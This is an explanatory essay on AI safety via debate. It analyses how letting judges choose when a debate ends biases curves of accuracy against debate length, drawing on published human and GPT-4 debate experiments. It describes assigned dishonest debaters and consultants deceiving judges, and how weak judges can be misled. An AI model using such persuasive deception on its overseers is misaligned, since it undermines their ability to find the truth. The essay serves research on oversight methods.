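# Chosen debate length as a source of bias in AI oversight experiments

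## Debate length and the four accuracy curves

Oversight debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two debaters, usually copies of one language model, argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than they do picks an answer. The judge can be a person or a weaker model. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* as a zero-sum training game, where each debater has a reason to point out the other's errors because only one can win. Their hope rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." A judge who could not find the answer alone may still be able to follow an objection to a specific false statement.

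"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice then says that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that the expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The judge's best guess changes after each of the last two speeches, so the verdict depends on where the debate stops.

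Researchers want to know whether, across many questions, longer debates make verdicts more or less accurate. In some experiments, though, the length of a debate depends on how the debate is going. A plot of accuracy against length then mixes the effect of extra rounds with differences between the questions that get them and those that don't.

A typical protocol starts with a question and two candidate answers, one of them correct. The judge states a credence, the probability they currently assign to an answer. Each debater writes an opening statement without seeing the other's. The debaters then reply to each other, and in many versions the judge asks questions and revises the credence during the debate. A round is one cycle of speeches, after which the judge can give a verdict.

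Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single informed adviser argues for an assigned answer that is right half the time. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, designed consultancy to represent the worst case of training on human ratings, in which raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, thought it was probably a weak baseline, because the adviser has to argue for a false answer half the time.

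Recent results with human judges are fairly encouraging. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of questions about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, but did not improve with consultancy. Results were mixed when weaker language models were the judges, and debate lowered their accuracy in some settings.

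Researchers also use "debate" to mean multi-agent debate, in which several language models exchange and revise answers, and a vote, a judge or a consensus rule turns these into one final answer. The models need not take opposing sides, and none of them has to be weaker than the rest. Multi-agent debate aims to produce a better answer, whereas oversight debate is meant to let a weaker party tell which answer is right. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) make much the same distinction in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. Multi-agent debate matters here because many of those systems stop when the models agree, which is one way debate length comes to depend on the question.

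### What a round adds

The theoretical case for longer debates comes from complexity theory. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, which roughly means it stays fast as questions grow. On its own, this judge can settle the class of problems known as P. If one debater supplies evidence, it can settle NP, the problems whose solutions are easy to check. Each further step of alternating argument lets the judge settle problems one level higher in a hierarchy of harder classes. If the number of steps can grow polynomially with the size of the question, a judge of perfectly played debate can settle PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

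In their example of counting primes, Alice states how many primes lie below 2^n and how many of those lie below the halfway point. If her total is false, her count for at least one half is also false, and Bob says which. She then splits that half in the same way. After about n exchanges, the dispute is about a single number, which the judge can check. If the debate stops after n/2 exchanges, a range of about 2^(n/2) numbers remains, which is too many to check when n is large.

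Irving and colleagues offer these results only as analogies. People and language models do not play perfectly, and an extra round gives a dishonest debater another chance to confuse the judge. Experiments that set the length in advance have had mixed results. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), an early experiment with language models as judges, the accuracy of GPT-3.5-Turbo fell after the second round. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a deliberately weakened judge did better with two speeches than with one, and better still with three. Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals from their debates and found no measurable change in the judge's performance.

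Such results are hard to compare partly because rounds vary in length. Michael and colleagues allowed 1,500 characters of argument per round, of which their human debaters used 1,319 on average and GPT-4, acting as a consultant, used 926. The GPT-4 consultancies averaged 4.2 rounds and the human debates 2.7, a difference of over 50%, but multiplying the averages gives only about 9% more text for the consultancies. Carro and colleagues limited each speech to 100 words, so their three rounds contain at most 600 words. Some papers also count single speeches, while others count full cycles.

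The number of rounds also differs from the depth of the argument. Irving and colleagues picture all the possible points and counterpoints on a question as a tree, and one debate as a single path through it. In their game, a debater who switches to a new line of argument concedes the old one, so every speech goes a step deeper. Real debaters change the subject, so they can spend five rounds on five separate quotations without getting past the first branches of the tree, or spend all five going deeper into the argument about one quotation.

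### Chosen and assigned length

Debate length is assigned, or exogenous, when the experimenter sets it without regard to the question or the course of the debate. Carro and colleagues did this by giving every debater three turns. Length is chosen, or endogenous, when someone or something that reacts to the debate decides when it ends. The stopping rule determines whether to stop or continue based on the debate so far. It may be a line of code or the judge's own sense of when to stop.

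In the experiment by Michael and colleagues at New York University, the judge chose when to end the debate. Irving and colleagues left that choice to the debaters. Their debate ends when one side resigns because it believes no further statement would change the judge's mind. They ruled out stopping when the judge merely feels able to decide. In the vacation example, a judge with that power might have settled on Bali before hearing about the passport.

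In much of multi-agent debate, rules in the software determine how long a debate runs. Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, found that almost all systems cap the number of rounds and that many stop earlier if the agents agree. Tillmann also found that in several studies agreement usually came within three rounds, with harder questions taking longer. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two language models discussed causal-reasoning questions from three classes of increasing difficulty. They immediately gave the same answer in 93% of cases in the easiest class, but disagreed on about a quarter of the questions in the hardest. A sample of the long discussions from that experiment therefore over-represents the harder classes, regardless of how discussion affected accuracy.

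### Four ways to draw accuracy against length

Statisticians distinguish these with potential-outcome notation. A potential outcome is the result a person or thing would have under a particular treatment, whether or not the treatment took place. The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) gives the example of a heart patient who would have one outcome with a transplant and another without it, but whose doctors see only one of the two.

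For a debate, let Y(k) be 1 if the verdict would be right had the debate run exactly k rounds, and 0 if it would be wrong. Let K be the number of rounds it actually ran. Each debate then has a potential outcome for every possible length: Y(1), Y(2), Y(3) and so on. The assumption that the accuracy recorded in the data equals Y(K) is called consistency.

In an invented debate, the judge leans the wrong way after round 1, leans the right way after round 2, and stops there. Then K = 2, Y(1) = 0 and Y(2) = 1. Y(3) is unknown. In a third round, the dishonest debater might have produced a good quotation and changed the judge's mind again.

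Writing E for the average over debates, and a vertical bar for "among those where", there are four different curves to draw:

- The ending-length curve, E[Y(K) | K = k], is accuracy among debates that ended at round k. Someone holding a finished debate would want it, to know how far to trust a verdict that took k rounds to reach.
- The surviving-debate curve, E[Y(k) | K ≥ k], is the accuracy of the judge's round-k verdict among debates that lasted at least k rounds. It tracks how well judges are doing at round k on the questions that have got that far.
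- The capped curve, E[Y(min(K, k))], is accuracy over all debates if each ends when it would have ended or at round k, whichever comes first. An experimenter deciding on a time limit needs this one.
- The fixed-length curve, E[Y(k)], is accuracy over all questions if every debate ran exactly k rounds. Its change from one k to the next is the average causal effect of the added round.

Each debate appears at exactly one point of the ending-length curve, so neighbouring points have no debates in common. The surviving-debate curve covers fewer debates as k grows. The other two curves include every debate at every k. The capped curve rises from k to k + 1 by P(K ≥ k + 1) × E[Y(k + 1) − Y(k) | K ≥ k + 1], which is the average gain from the extra round among debates that would reach round k + 1, times their share of all debates.

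The four curves also require different data. The ending-length curve requires only final verdicts and debate lengths. The surviving-debate and capped curves require the judge's verdict after every round, which is available in experiments that record the judge's credence each round. The fixed-length curve requires Y(k) even for debates that stopped before round k, where it is never observed.

A debate that went on to round 4 may not give the right value for Y(2). *Causal Inference* warns that a potential outcome is not well defined when the treatment comes in several versions, and "two rounds" has at least two versions, a debate that ends after round 2 and the first two rounds of a longer debate. Debaters who know that round 2 is the last may use their best evidence there, and a judge may think harder about a final verdict than about an interim one. An experimenter has to specify the version,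 for example two rounds announced in advance.

The notation also assumes that the length of one debate does not affect the verdict in another. Judges who learn the right answer after each debate, as in the New York University experiment, could well carry lessons into later ones. Carro and colleagues avoided this by showing each participant a single debate.

### When the curves agree

Suppose the experimenter draws each debate's length from a hat. K is then independent of the potential outcomes: knowing how long a debate ran gives no information about how its verdict would have turned out at any length. In that case

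E[Y(K) | K = k] = E[Y(k) | K = k] = E[Y(k)].

The first step substitutes k for K, since K equals k in every debate being averaged. The second step uses independence, which makes the debates that ran k rounds a fair sample of all debates. The ending-length curve therefore equals the fixed-length curve. By the same reasoning, with K ≥ k in place of K = k, the surviving-debate curve also equals the fixed-length curve.

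Even when debate lengths are independent, the capped curve generally differs from the fixed-length curve E[Y(k)]. Some debates end before round k, so the capped curve is a weighted average of the fixed-length accuracies at rounds 1 to k. The two curves are equal at k if no debate ends before round k, or if the weighted average of the earlier accuracies happens to equal E[Y(k)].

Confounding is the failure of that independence. UC Davis' *Chapter 7*, a set of course notes on the causal inference textbook by Hernán and Robins, gives an invented example of 20 people and a cholesterol drug that has no effect on either sex. Half the men die and none of the women do, and doctors give the drug to 80% of the men and 20% of the women. As a result, 40% of the treated die, compared with 10% of the untreated, so the drug appears to increase deaths. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication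 when the reason for giving the treatment is itself a risk factor. Debate length is confounded in the same way when a judge asks for another round because the question is hard.

This bias can also make a treatment look better than it is. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) simulates 500 patients and a harmful treatment whose average effect is close to −0.5. When a "perfect doctor" who knows how each patient will respond treats only those it won't harm, the treated patients do 2.17 points better than the untreated. When a "clueless doctor" decides by coin flip, the difference is −0.55, close to the true effect. A judge with a good sense of which debates would benefit from another round is a little like the perfect doctor, and could make extra rounds look more helpful than they would be if every debate had to include them.

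A weaker condition, which *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls ignorability, is sometimes enough. It requires treatment to be independent of the potential outcomes among cases that share the same values of some set of variables. For debates, those variables would have to capture everything the stopping rule depends on that is also related to the verdict. This is hard to achieve with a human judge, who reacts to the whole transcript and to a private sense of doubt.

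### Difficulty and contestedness

A "hard" question can be difficult, meaning the judge is more likely to err at any given debate length, or contested, meaning both sides keep finding arguments. These two properties affect the bias in different ways.

Experimenters have measured difficulty in several ways. Michael and colleagues used reading-comprehension questions that most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but every reader got right with unlimited time. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) classed a question as easy if the debating model chose the correct option, which it did on about 66% of questions. Judges of debates were right on 82.5% of the easy questions and 65.7% of the others.

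Contestedness is less well measured. Michael and colleagues asked debaters afterwards how correct the official answer was, and 10% of the ratings were at the midpoint of the scale, which meant the answer was wholly ambiguous or arguable. These ratings are only a proxy for contestedness, because a question's ambiguity doesn't determine how much debaters can say about it.

A question can be difficult even when the debate over it is barely contested. For example, a false answer may suit the judge's intuition while the honest debater overlooks the passage that refutes it. The judge then accepts the false answer after one round, which lowers accuracy among short debates. In another debate, the losing side may produce a new quotation every round, although the judge has leaned towards the right answer since the opening statements. That debate runs long, and the judge still decides correctly.

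They can also occur together. Michael and colleagues worried about questions where the best strategy for both sides produces arguments too complex for the judge to understand, leading to a stalemate. Such debates would tend to run long and end in error.

Contestedness mainly affects K, the length at which a debate ends, while difficulty describes the potential outcomes Y(k). If a stopping rule responded only to contestedness, and contestedness were unrelated to the potential outcomes, the ending-length and fixed-length curves would still coincide. The most plausible link between contestedness and the potential outcomes is the judge's doubt, because a judge who is unsure of the answer is more likely both to be wrong and to ask for another round.

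## How human judges decide to end a debate

In the New York University experiment, a judge in doubt could always ask for another round, for a small score penalty. Michael and colleagues ran 413 sessions, all with human judges, between February and August 2023. People argued in 154 debates and 96 consultancies, and GPT-4 replaced the human experts in another 87 debates and 76 consultancies.

The questions came from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice reading questions about long texts, and concerned science fiction stories of about 27,700 characters. Michael and colleagues chose questions that were hard to answer after a quick read. They also required that each question need more than a sentence or two of context, because a single quotation might otherwise settle the debate. Each session set the right answer against the wrong answer that earlier readers had most often called the best distractor.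 Only the debaters had read the story, and the judge saw only the passages they quoted. General knowledge was little help with invented stories, and in 91% of debates the judge's initial probability for each answer was within five percentage points of 50%.

Nineteen people, twelve of them undergraduates on the university's debate team, took turns debating and judging. Each debater could write up to 750 characters per speech, including up to 250 characters of quotation that the software marked as genuine. The judge saw both speeches of a round together, because dishonest debaters often took longer to write and the delay could have given them away. The judge then wrote comments or questions, entered a credence, and either continued the debate or ended it.

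One question was why a Russian spy called Pashkov sold small arms to some Cubans. The right answer was that he wanted a scapegoat, and the wrong answer was that he wanted to make trouble for the Americans. In the human debate, the judge assigned the right answer a probability of 50% at the start, 30% after the first round, 60% after the second and 99% after the third, then ended the debate. If we treat these interim probabilities as final verdicts, the judge would have been wrong after one round and right after two or three, so Y(1) = 0, Y(2) = 1 and Y(3) = 1.

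The other sessions on the same question varied widely in length. The human consultancy ran for 11 rounds and ended in the wrong answer. The GPT-4 debate ran for seven rounds and the GPT-4 consultancy for three, and both ended in the right answer. Michael and colleagues picked these transcripts for the contrast, so they aren't typical, but they show that the length of a debate depends on who is arguing as well as on the question.

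### What another round has to be worth

The judge's score was

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the final credence in the right answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. The best possible score is zero. Before the charge for length, a judge who stops at 50% scores −1 whichever answer is right. A judge who stops at 99% scores −0.01 if the favoured answer is right and −6.6 if it is wrong. Judges competed on a leaderboard of average scores, but earned the same hourly wage regardless.

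The penalty of 0.05 per round was meant to keep debaters from quoting the entire story, which they could have done with unlimited rounds and no penalty. The judge would then have known as much as the debaters did.

Suppose the judge is calibrated, so that answers to which they give 70% are right 70% of the time. If their credence in answer A is p, then by stopping now they can expect

p log₂(p) + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) = −H(p),

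leaving aside the charge for earlier rounds, which they have to pay anyway. H(p) is the entropy of the judge's belief, a measure of uncertainty in bits. It is 1 bit at 50%, 0.47 at 90% and 0.08 at 99%. Reporting anything other than their real belief would lower the expected score, so a judge who wants a good average should report honestly when they stop.

Another round will move the credence to some new value p′, which the judge can't know in advance. They would then expect −E[H(p′)] − 0.05. The extra round therefore pays if

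H(p) − E[H(p′)] > 0.05.

In words, another round is worth its price if the judge expects it to cut entropy by more than 0.05 bits.

Some invented numbers show how demanding this is. Suppose a round is worth having only if it is expected to cut entropy by at least 0.05 bits. A judge at 50% expects the next round to move them to either 64% or 36%, with equal probability. The expected cut is 0.057 bits, so the round is just worth having. A judge at 90% expects a two-thirds chance of moving to 95% and a one-third chance of moving to 80%. The expected cut is only 0.037 bits, so they should stop. Above about 99.4%, less than 0.05 bits of entropy remains, so even a round that was certain to reveal the answer would not be worth having.

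Under this rule, the judge considers only the next round. But a round that isn't worth adding on its own can be if it makes a later round more useful. For example, a judge may need one round to find out which passage matters and another to read it. Two rounds together are worth adding if the judge expects them to cut entropy by more than 0.10 bits.

A judge who follows the rule will end debates that are nearly settled and also debates that are stuck. A judge at 55% whose debaters only repeat themselves is still very uncertain but can't expect another round to help. The judge of the seven-round GPT-4 debate about Pashkov stopped at 65% with the comment "circular at this point". In feedback sessions, participants concluded that a judge who was learning little should consider stopping with low confidence. Doubt therefore lengthens a debate only while the judge still expects to learn something,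 and a short debate may have ended because the judge was confident or because the judge had given up on learning more.

Michael and colleagues chose a penalty of 0.05 per round after pilot sessions. They reasoned that a judge at 90% would gain from another round even if their confidence rose by only 2 percentage points, and the entropy at 92% is indeed 0.067 bits lower than at 90%. But a calibrated judge can't expect their confidence to rise, because if they did, they should already have raised it. A round that is equally likely to move them from 90% to 92% or to 88% cuts entropy by about 0.003 bits on average, far less than the penalty. The incentive to continue was therefore weaker than the pilot calculation suggests, which may help to explain why judges still stopped earlier than the researchers wanted. Michael and colleagues instead attributed this to the time and effort of judging another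 round, which weren't included in the score.

Overconfidence probably contributed too. In human debates, judges who ended with at least 95% confidence were right 88% of the time. A judge with that much confidence believes that at most 0.29 bits of entropy remain, but an 88% success rate corresponds to 0.53 bits, so the judge undervalues the next round. Judges in these debates tended to be underconfident when their confidence was below 90%, which would have led them to request rounds they didn't need.

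### Lengths and accuracy in the four conditions

| Condition | Sessions | Rounds (mean ± spread) | Accuracy | Bits gained per round | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 2.7 ± 1.1 | 84% | 0.09 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 4.0 ± 2.4 | 74% | 0.01 | −1.24 |
| AI debate | 87 | 3.8 ± 2.6 | 78% | 0.00 | −1.20 |
| AI consultancy | 76 | 4.2 ± 3.8 | 80% | 0.01 | −1.16 |

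In the 2023 study by Michael and colleagues, human debates were the shortest sessions and the most accurate. Their ten-point lead in accuracy over human consultancies was statistically significant (p = 0.04), and remained barely so when the researchers allowed for differences between judges (p = 0.0487). They found no significant difference between debate and consultancy with GPT-4. However, in an experiment that Carro and colleagues published in 2026, a much stronger model helped human judges through debate but not through consultancy.

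The table shows how much the judge's credence in the right answer rose per round, measured in bits on a logarithmic scale. Human debate was the only condition in which the average round raised it enough to offset the 0.05 penalty for each round. Michael and colleagues point out that in the other three conditions, the average judge would have scored better by reporting 50% at the start and stopping immediately.

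Those judges did learn something, since they started near 50% and ended up right 74% to 80% of the time. The logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so accuracy can rise while the average number of bits barely moves. A hypothetical judge who is right in 80% of sessions would average −0.72 bits by stating 80% confidence each time, which is 0.28 bits better than a coin flip. If the same judge stated 99% each time, they would average −1.34 bits and appear to have lost information.

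This also helps to explain why judges stayed for four rounds that gained them almost no points. A judge who goes from 50% to 95% confidence in an answer reduces their entropy by 0.71 bits whether or not the answer is right, so they can follow the entropy rule as far as they can tell and still lose points.

The sessions seem to have run long for different reasons. GPT-4 was a poor source of evidence. In debates, 35% of what it quoted repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for human debaters, so judges kept asking for something new. Human consultants quoted more of the story per round than debaters did, but they were much better liars than GPT-4 and deceived the judge in 40% of the sessions where they argued for the wrong answer. With no opponent to point out what the consultant had left out, the judge had to find it. Participants reinforced this habit in the feedback sessions by advising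 one another to press consultants for plenty of evidence and to ask for longer versions of their quotations.

The comparison between protocols therefore includes their stopping behaviour. With D for debate and C for consultancy, the ten-point lead is an estimate of

E[Y_D(K_D)] − E[Y_C(K_C)],

where K_D and K_C are the lengths that judges chose under each protocol. It is not the difference between the protocols at two rounds, or at four. If the later rounds of a consultancy help the judge, then cutting consultancies to the length of debates would widen the gap. If those rounds mostly give a dishonest consultant more room, cutting them would narrow it.

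The gap could even come entirely from when judges stop. Suppose two protocols would each give 70% accuracy after one round and 85% after three. If judges always stop after one round in the first and after three in the second, the second leads by 15 points, although the protocols are equally good at any given length. This might not matter to someone choosing a protocol for practical use, because better stopping is an advantage if judges in practice will stop the same way. Michael and colleagues present their accuracy figures like this, as what debate achieves when the judge's time is limited. But the figures can't support a claim that a judge learns more from a round of debate than from a round of consultancy, and they might change under a different penalty per round, which an experimenter could vary at random.

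Letting judges decide when to end the debate may also have discouraged debaters from lying. Michael and colleagues argue that the judge could always call another round, in which the opponent would expose the lie.

### Stopping too soon

Michael and colleagues read every human debate that ended in a wrong verdict and labelled the causes, often more than one per debate. The most common cause, found in 46% of these debates, was that the honest debater failed to use important evidence. In 38% the judge missed a clear argument, and in 29% the dishonest debater played on a false intuition. In 25% the judge stopped after a single round, and in 8% the judge switched sides and stopped at once. Only about 24 of the 154 debates ended in a wrong verdict, so the last two percentages represent only about six debates and two debates, respectively.

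Stopping a debate after one round is riskier than it looks, because the opening statements are simultaneous and the judge has heard no rebuttal. One judge did this in a debate about whether the narrator of a story felt any emotion about killing a man called Peter. The honest debater quoted a line about a tear on the narrator's cheek. The judge thought this was weak evidence, expected little more, and ended the debate assigning 70% probability to the wrong answer. At 70% there are still 0.88 bits of entropy, so another round would have been worthwhile if it removed about 6% of the judge's uncertainty.

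Judges sometimes stopped for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Participants could take their turns whenever they logged in, and some debates lasted more than a week. In one session, a debater gave up arguing and asked for the judge's vote because it would make them happy. The judge then ended the debate with a correct verdict, remarking that it had taken too long. Such impatience makes it harder to infer the stopping rule from the transcript. It can also reduce the bias from chosen length, because a stop caused by elapsed time is closer to an assigned length than one caused by the judge's doubts.

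To keep judges from stopping too early, Michael and colleagues suggest requiring an extra round after the first one and after any change of side. One judge chose to wait in this way during a nine-round consultancy. They leaned towards the wrong answer for most of the first six rounds, changed sides in the seventh, and reached 90% confidence in the eighth. They then asked the consultant whether they had missed anything, and gave the correct verdict after hearing the reply.

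A compulsory second round would also help with the measurement problem. Every debate would reach round 2, so at that round the surviving-debate curve would cover all the questions and match the fixed-length curve, provided the judge's interim verdicts are as careful as final ones. From round 3 on, length would again depend on the judge. Requiring another round whenever the judge changes sides would not help in this way, because those changes depend on how the debate is going.

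In pilot sessions, the judge stayed silent and the debate continued until both debaters agreed to end it. Like debates ended by judges, these often finished too early, because the honest debater knew the story and overestimated how convincing their case looked to someone who hadn't read it. At other times, dishonest debaters drew honest ones into arguing the same point repeatedly. The debaters could not tell what the judge had failed to understand, so Michael and colleagues let the judge decide when to stop.

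When judges stop hastily on a wrong answer, mistakes collect in the short debates, which makes extra rounds look helpful. Difficulty has the opposite effect on the ending-length curve when hard questions run long, because the added mistakes in long debates make extra rounds look harmful. The two effects could cancel and leave the curve flat.

The size of the second effect depends on which debates the hasty judges cut short. Suppose that judges would be right 70% of the time if every debate ended after one round. Careful judges stop after one round only when they are sure, and they get 36 of 40 such debates right, or 90%. Hasty judges stop after one round whether or not they are sure, and they get 14 of 20 right, or 70%. Including the hasty judges lowers one-round accuracy from 90% to 83%, which is still well above the 70% for debates fixed at one round.

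The left-hand end falls below the fixed-length curve only if the hasty stops are concentrated on debates where the judge is wrong. If only 4 of those 20 verdicts were right, while accuracy after one round across all debates stayed at 70%, accuracy in one-round debates would be 67%. (All these figures are invented.) Hasty stops could be concentrated this way if a false answer looks obviously true, so that the judge sees no point in going on, or if the judges who hurry are also the weaker ones. Judges did differ in skill. The best two made no mistakes in the 36 human debates they judged between them, but Michael and colleagues do not report whether the better judges took more rounds.

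They also labelled only the mistakes, so it isn't known how many one-round debates ended with the right answer. One-round debates account for a quarter of all mistakes, so they were less accurate than average if they made up less than a quarter of all debates. Cantelli's inequality limits how much of a distribution can lie far to one side of its mean. If the spread of 1.1 rounds in the table is a standard deviation, the inequality implies that at most about 30% of debates, or 45, ended after one round. Six one-round debates ended in mistakes, so their accuracy would be at most about 87%.

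The real figure was probably lower. A hypothetical distribution with 15% of debates ending after one round, 30% after two, 33% after three, 16% after four and 6% after five has almost exactly the published mean and spread. With that distribution, 23 debates would have ended after one round, and judges would have been right in 17 of them, or 74%. Early stops therefore seem likely to have lowered the left-hand end of the curve in this experiment, though six mistakes are weak evidence.

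### Evidence from repeated questions

The same study contains some evidence against a strong effect of difficulty. Michael and colleagues held more than one debate on some questions. If the question largely determined the outcome, correctness would have a clearly lower variance within questions than across all debates. The variance was instead higher within questions, at 0.15 versus 0.13 overall in human debates, 0.21 versus 0.20 in human consultancies, and 0.21 versus 0.17 in AI debates.

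They ran this check to defend their significance tests, which treat the debates as independent. The check is weak evidence that questions barely differ in difficulty.

Human debates averaged 1.45 per question. That implies about 107 questions, of which at most about 48 can have had a second debate. For a question with two debates, the sample variance is 0 if the verdicts agree and 0.5 if they don't, so an average of 0.15 means that about 30% of the pairs disagreed. With 48 pairs, the standard error of that average is about 0.03.

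Suppose accuracy was 98% on half the questions and 70% on the other half, which most people would call a large difference in difficulty. Overall accuracy would be 84%, as in the experiment. The overall variance would be 0.134, and the variance within questions would be 0.115. The gap of 0.02 is smaller than the standard error, so the check would usually miss the difference in difficulty. In the experiment, the variance within questions was higher than the overall variance. This must be partly chance, because over a full set of questions the average variance within them can't exceed the total.

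The selection of questions also limits what the check can show. Michael and colleagues had removed questions that a hurried reader could answer or that a quotation or two might settle, so the remaining questions varied less in difficulty than an ordinary set would. Difficulty could matter much more in an experiment that mixed easy and hard questions.

The check has another weakness that even thousands of debates would not fix. It uses verdicts from debates whose lengths the judges chose. A judge who keeps going until they reach a certain confidence will spend more rounds on harder questions and may end up equally accurate on all of them. The variance within questions would then match the overall variance, even though the questions differed greatly in difficulty and therefore in debate length. Detecting this would require knowing whether debates on the same question tended to have similar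 lengths, which Michael and colleagues do not report.

Some of their other results suggest that the question did matter in certain cases. They attributed 13% of the mistakes in human debates to bad questions. They also estimated, from the debaters' ratings of the official answers, that even an ideal judge would be right only about 92.5% of the time. In one debate both answers were wrong, as the debater arguing against the official answer pointed out in their first line. The judge asked for a second round, was deeply confused after it, and ended the debate with 60% confidence in the official answer. When a question is flawed in this way, the verdict will be doubtful however long the debate runs.

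### Accuracy by number of rounds

Neither the paper nor its appendices report accuracy by the number of rounds. Michael, Rein and Bowman (2023) released the data through the university's archive as *Data for "Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts"*, but the accompanying description doesn't include this breakdown either. Anyone with the length and final verdict of each session could easily calculate it.

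The appendices contain 20 transcripts drawn at random, five from each condition. Judges chose the right answer in all eight sessions that ended after one or two rounds, and in nine of the 12 longer ones. This pattern would be expected if harder questions led to both longer sessions and more mistakes, but all three mistakes would fall among the longer sessions about one time in five even if length and accuracy were unrelated. The sample also combines sessions argued by people with sessions argued by GPT-4, and debates with consultancies, and these conditions differ in both length and accuracy.

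The transcripts also include a credence for every round, which could be used to draw the surviving-debate and capped curves. But only the final credence counted towards the score, and some judges were casual about the others. In several sampled sessions, the judge left the credence at 50% until the last round and then jumped to 99%. In another, a judge demanding new evidence from GPT-4 put 99% against its answer, then returned to 50% one round later.

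## Why accuracy can fall with length even when every round helps

Even if Michael and colleagues had published accuracy by debate length, the curve could have been badly misleading. In the following invented example, each extra round makes verdicts more accurate on every kind of question, yet longer debates end in wrong verdicts more often.

Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard. On easy questions, judges would be right 90% of the time if every debate ran one round, 94% if it ran two and 96% if it ran three. On hard questions, the figures would be 55%, 62% and 68%. Of the debates on easy questions, 60% end after the first round, 30% after the second and 10% after the third. For hard questions, the shares are 10%, 30% and 60%. Suppose also that among questions of the same kind, a debate's length is unrelated to how the verdict would turn out.

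Out of 2,000 debates, 600 easy and 100 hard ones end after one round. Judges get 540 of the easy ones and 55 of the hard ones right, or 595 out of 700 (85%). Another 300 of each kind end after two rounds, and judges get 282 of the easy ones and 186 of the hard ones right (78%). The remaining 100 easy and 600 hard debates run for three rounds, and judges get 96 of the easy ones and 408 of the hard ones right (72%).

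The surviving-debate curve at round 2 covers the 400 easy and 900 hard debates that got that far. Judges would be right in 376 of the easy debates and 558 of the hard ones, or 71.8% overall. With a cap of two rounds, these 934 correct verdicts and the 595 from one-round debates add up to 1,529 out of 2,000. The fixed-length curve is the average of the easy and hard accuracy figures, because each kind makes up half the questions.

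| Curve | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending-length | 85.0% | 78.0% | 72.0% |
| Surviving-debate | 72.5% | 71.8% | 72.0% |
| Capped | 72.5% | 76.5% | 78.4% |
| Fixed-length | 72.5% | 78.0% | 82.0% |

The surviving-debate curve is almost flat because each round's gain roughly offsets the loss of easy questions that have dropped out. The capped curve rises, but by less than the fixed-length curve, since most easy debates and some hard ones never use the extra rounds. The ending-length curve falls by 13 points. Accuracy rises with length within each group but falls when the groups are combined, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox.

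### The size of the bias

Let D_k be 1 for debates that end at round k and 0 for all others. Accuracy among debates that end at round k is E[Y(k)D_k] / P(K = k). Subtracting the fixed-length accuracy gives

E[Y(k) | K = k] − E[Y(k)] = Cov(Y(k), D_k) / P(K = k).

The bias is positive when debates that end at round k are ones where the judge would tend to be right after k rounds, and negative when they are ones where the judge would tend to be wrong. With two kinds of question, and length unrelated to the verdict within each kind, it simplifies to

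(s_k − s) × (a_easy(k) − a_hard(k)),

where s_k is the share of easy questions among debates that end at round k, s is their share overall, and a is accuracy at round k. In the example, easy questions make up six-sevenths of the one-round debates, half of the two-round debates and one-seventh of the three-round debates. The bias is therefore +12.5 points at round 1, zero at round 2 and −10 points at round 3. Two extra rounds raise accuracy by 9.5 points, but the bias shifts by −22.5 points over the same interval, which leaves the observed fall of 13.

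Much weaker sorting would be enough to hide the gain. If easy questions made up 65% of one-round debates, 50% of two-round debates and 35% of three-round debates, the ending-length curve would be flat at about 78%. A researcher might then conclude that debate length makes no difference.

### A per-round error rate where there is none

Someone who sees the falling curve may want to explain it with a model in which every round has some chance of spoiling a verdict. The simplest version is

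accuracy at round k = a(1 − ε)^(k−1),

where ε is the proportion of right verdicts that each round loses. With a = 85% and ε = 8%, the model gives 85.0%, 78.2% and 71.9%, almost exactly the observed figures. It fits so well only because the invented questions happen to sort themselves at a steady rate. There is no such loss in the example, since every extra round helps.

The estimate gets worse if the researcher allows for guessing. A judge choosing between two answers would be right half the time by chance, so it seems natural to model the judge's advantage over 50%. That advantage is 35 percentage points after one round, 28 after two and 22 after three, which closely fits a constant loss of about 21% per round.

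Acting on either estimate would lower accuracy. The researcher might stop every debate after one round, hoping for the 85% accuracy that one-round debates achieved. Accuracy would instead fall to 72.5%, from the 78.4% that judges reached when they chose the length themselves. If the researcher knew which questions were easy, they could recover the true gain by comparing debates on equally difficult questions or by reweighting the debates.

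### A judge who always stops at the same credence

So far we have assumed that a debate's length depends only on the kind of question. But judges also react to the evidence, which creates a bias even if all questions are equally hard. A debate in which the evidence happens to be clear early tends to end early and reach the right verdict.

Suppose a judge stops as soon as their credence in either answer reaches c, say 90%. Let H_k be everything the judge has seen by the end of round k, and let C_k be their credence at that point in the answer they favour. If the judge is calibrated, the favoured answer is right with probability C_k given that history:

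E[Y(k) | H_k] = C_k.

The judge decides whether to stop after round k using only H_k. For someone who knows H_k, the fact that the debate stopped there gives no further information about the verdict. Averaging over the histories that lead to a stop at round k gives

E[Y(k) | K = k] = E[E[Y(k) | H_k] | K = k] = E[C_k | K = k].

If the judge always stops at exactly c, the last expression equals c. The ending-length curve is therefore flat at c, whether the judge learns a lot or almost nothing from each round. When rounds are less informative, the judge needs more of them to reach c.

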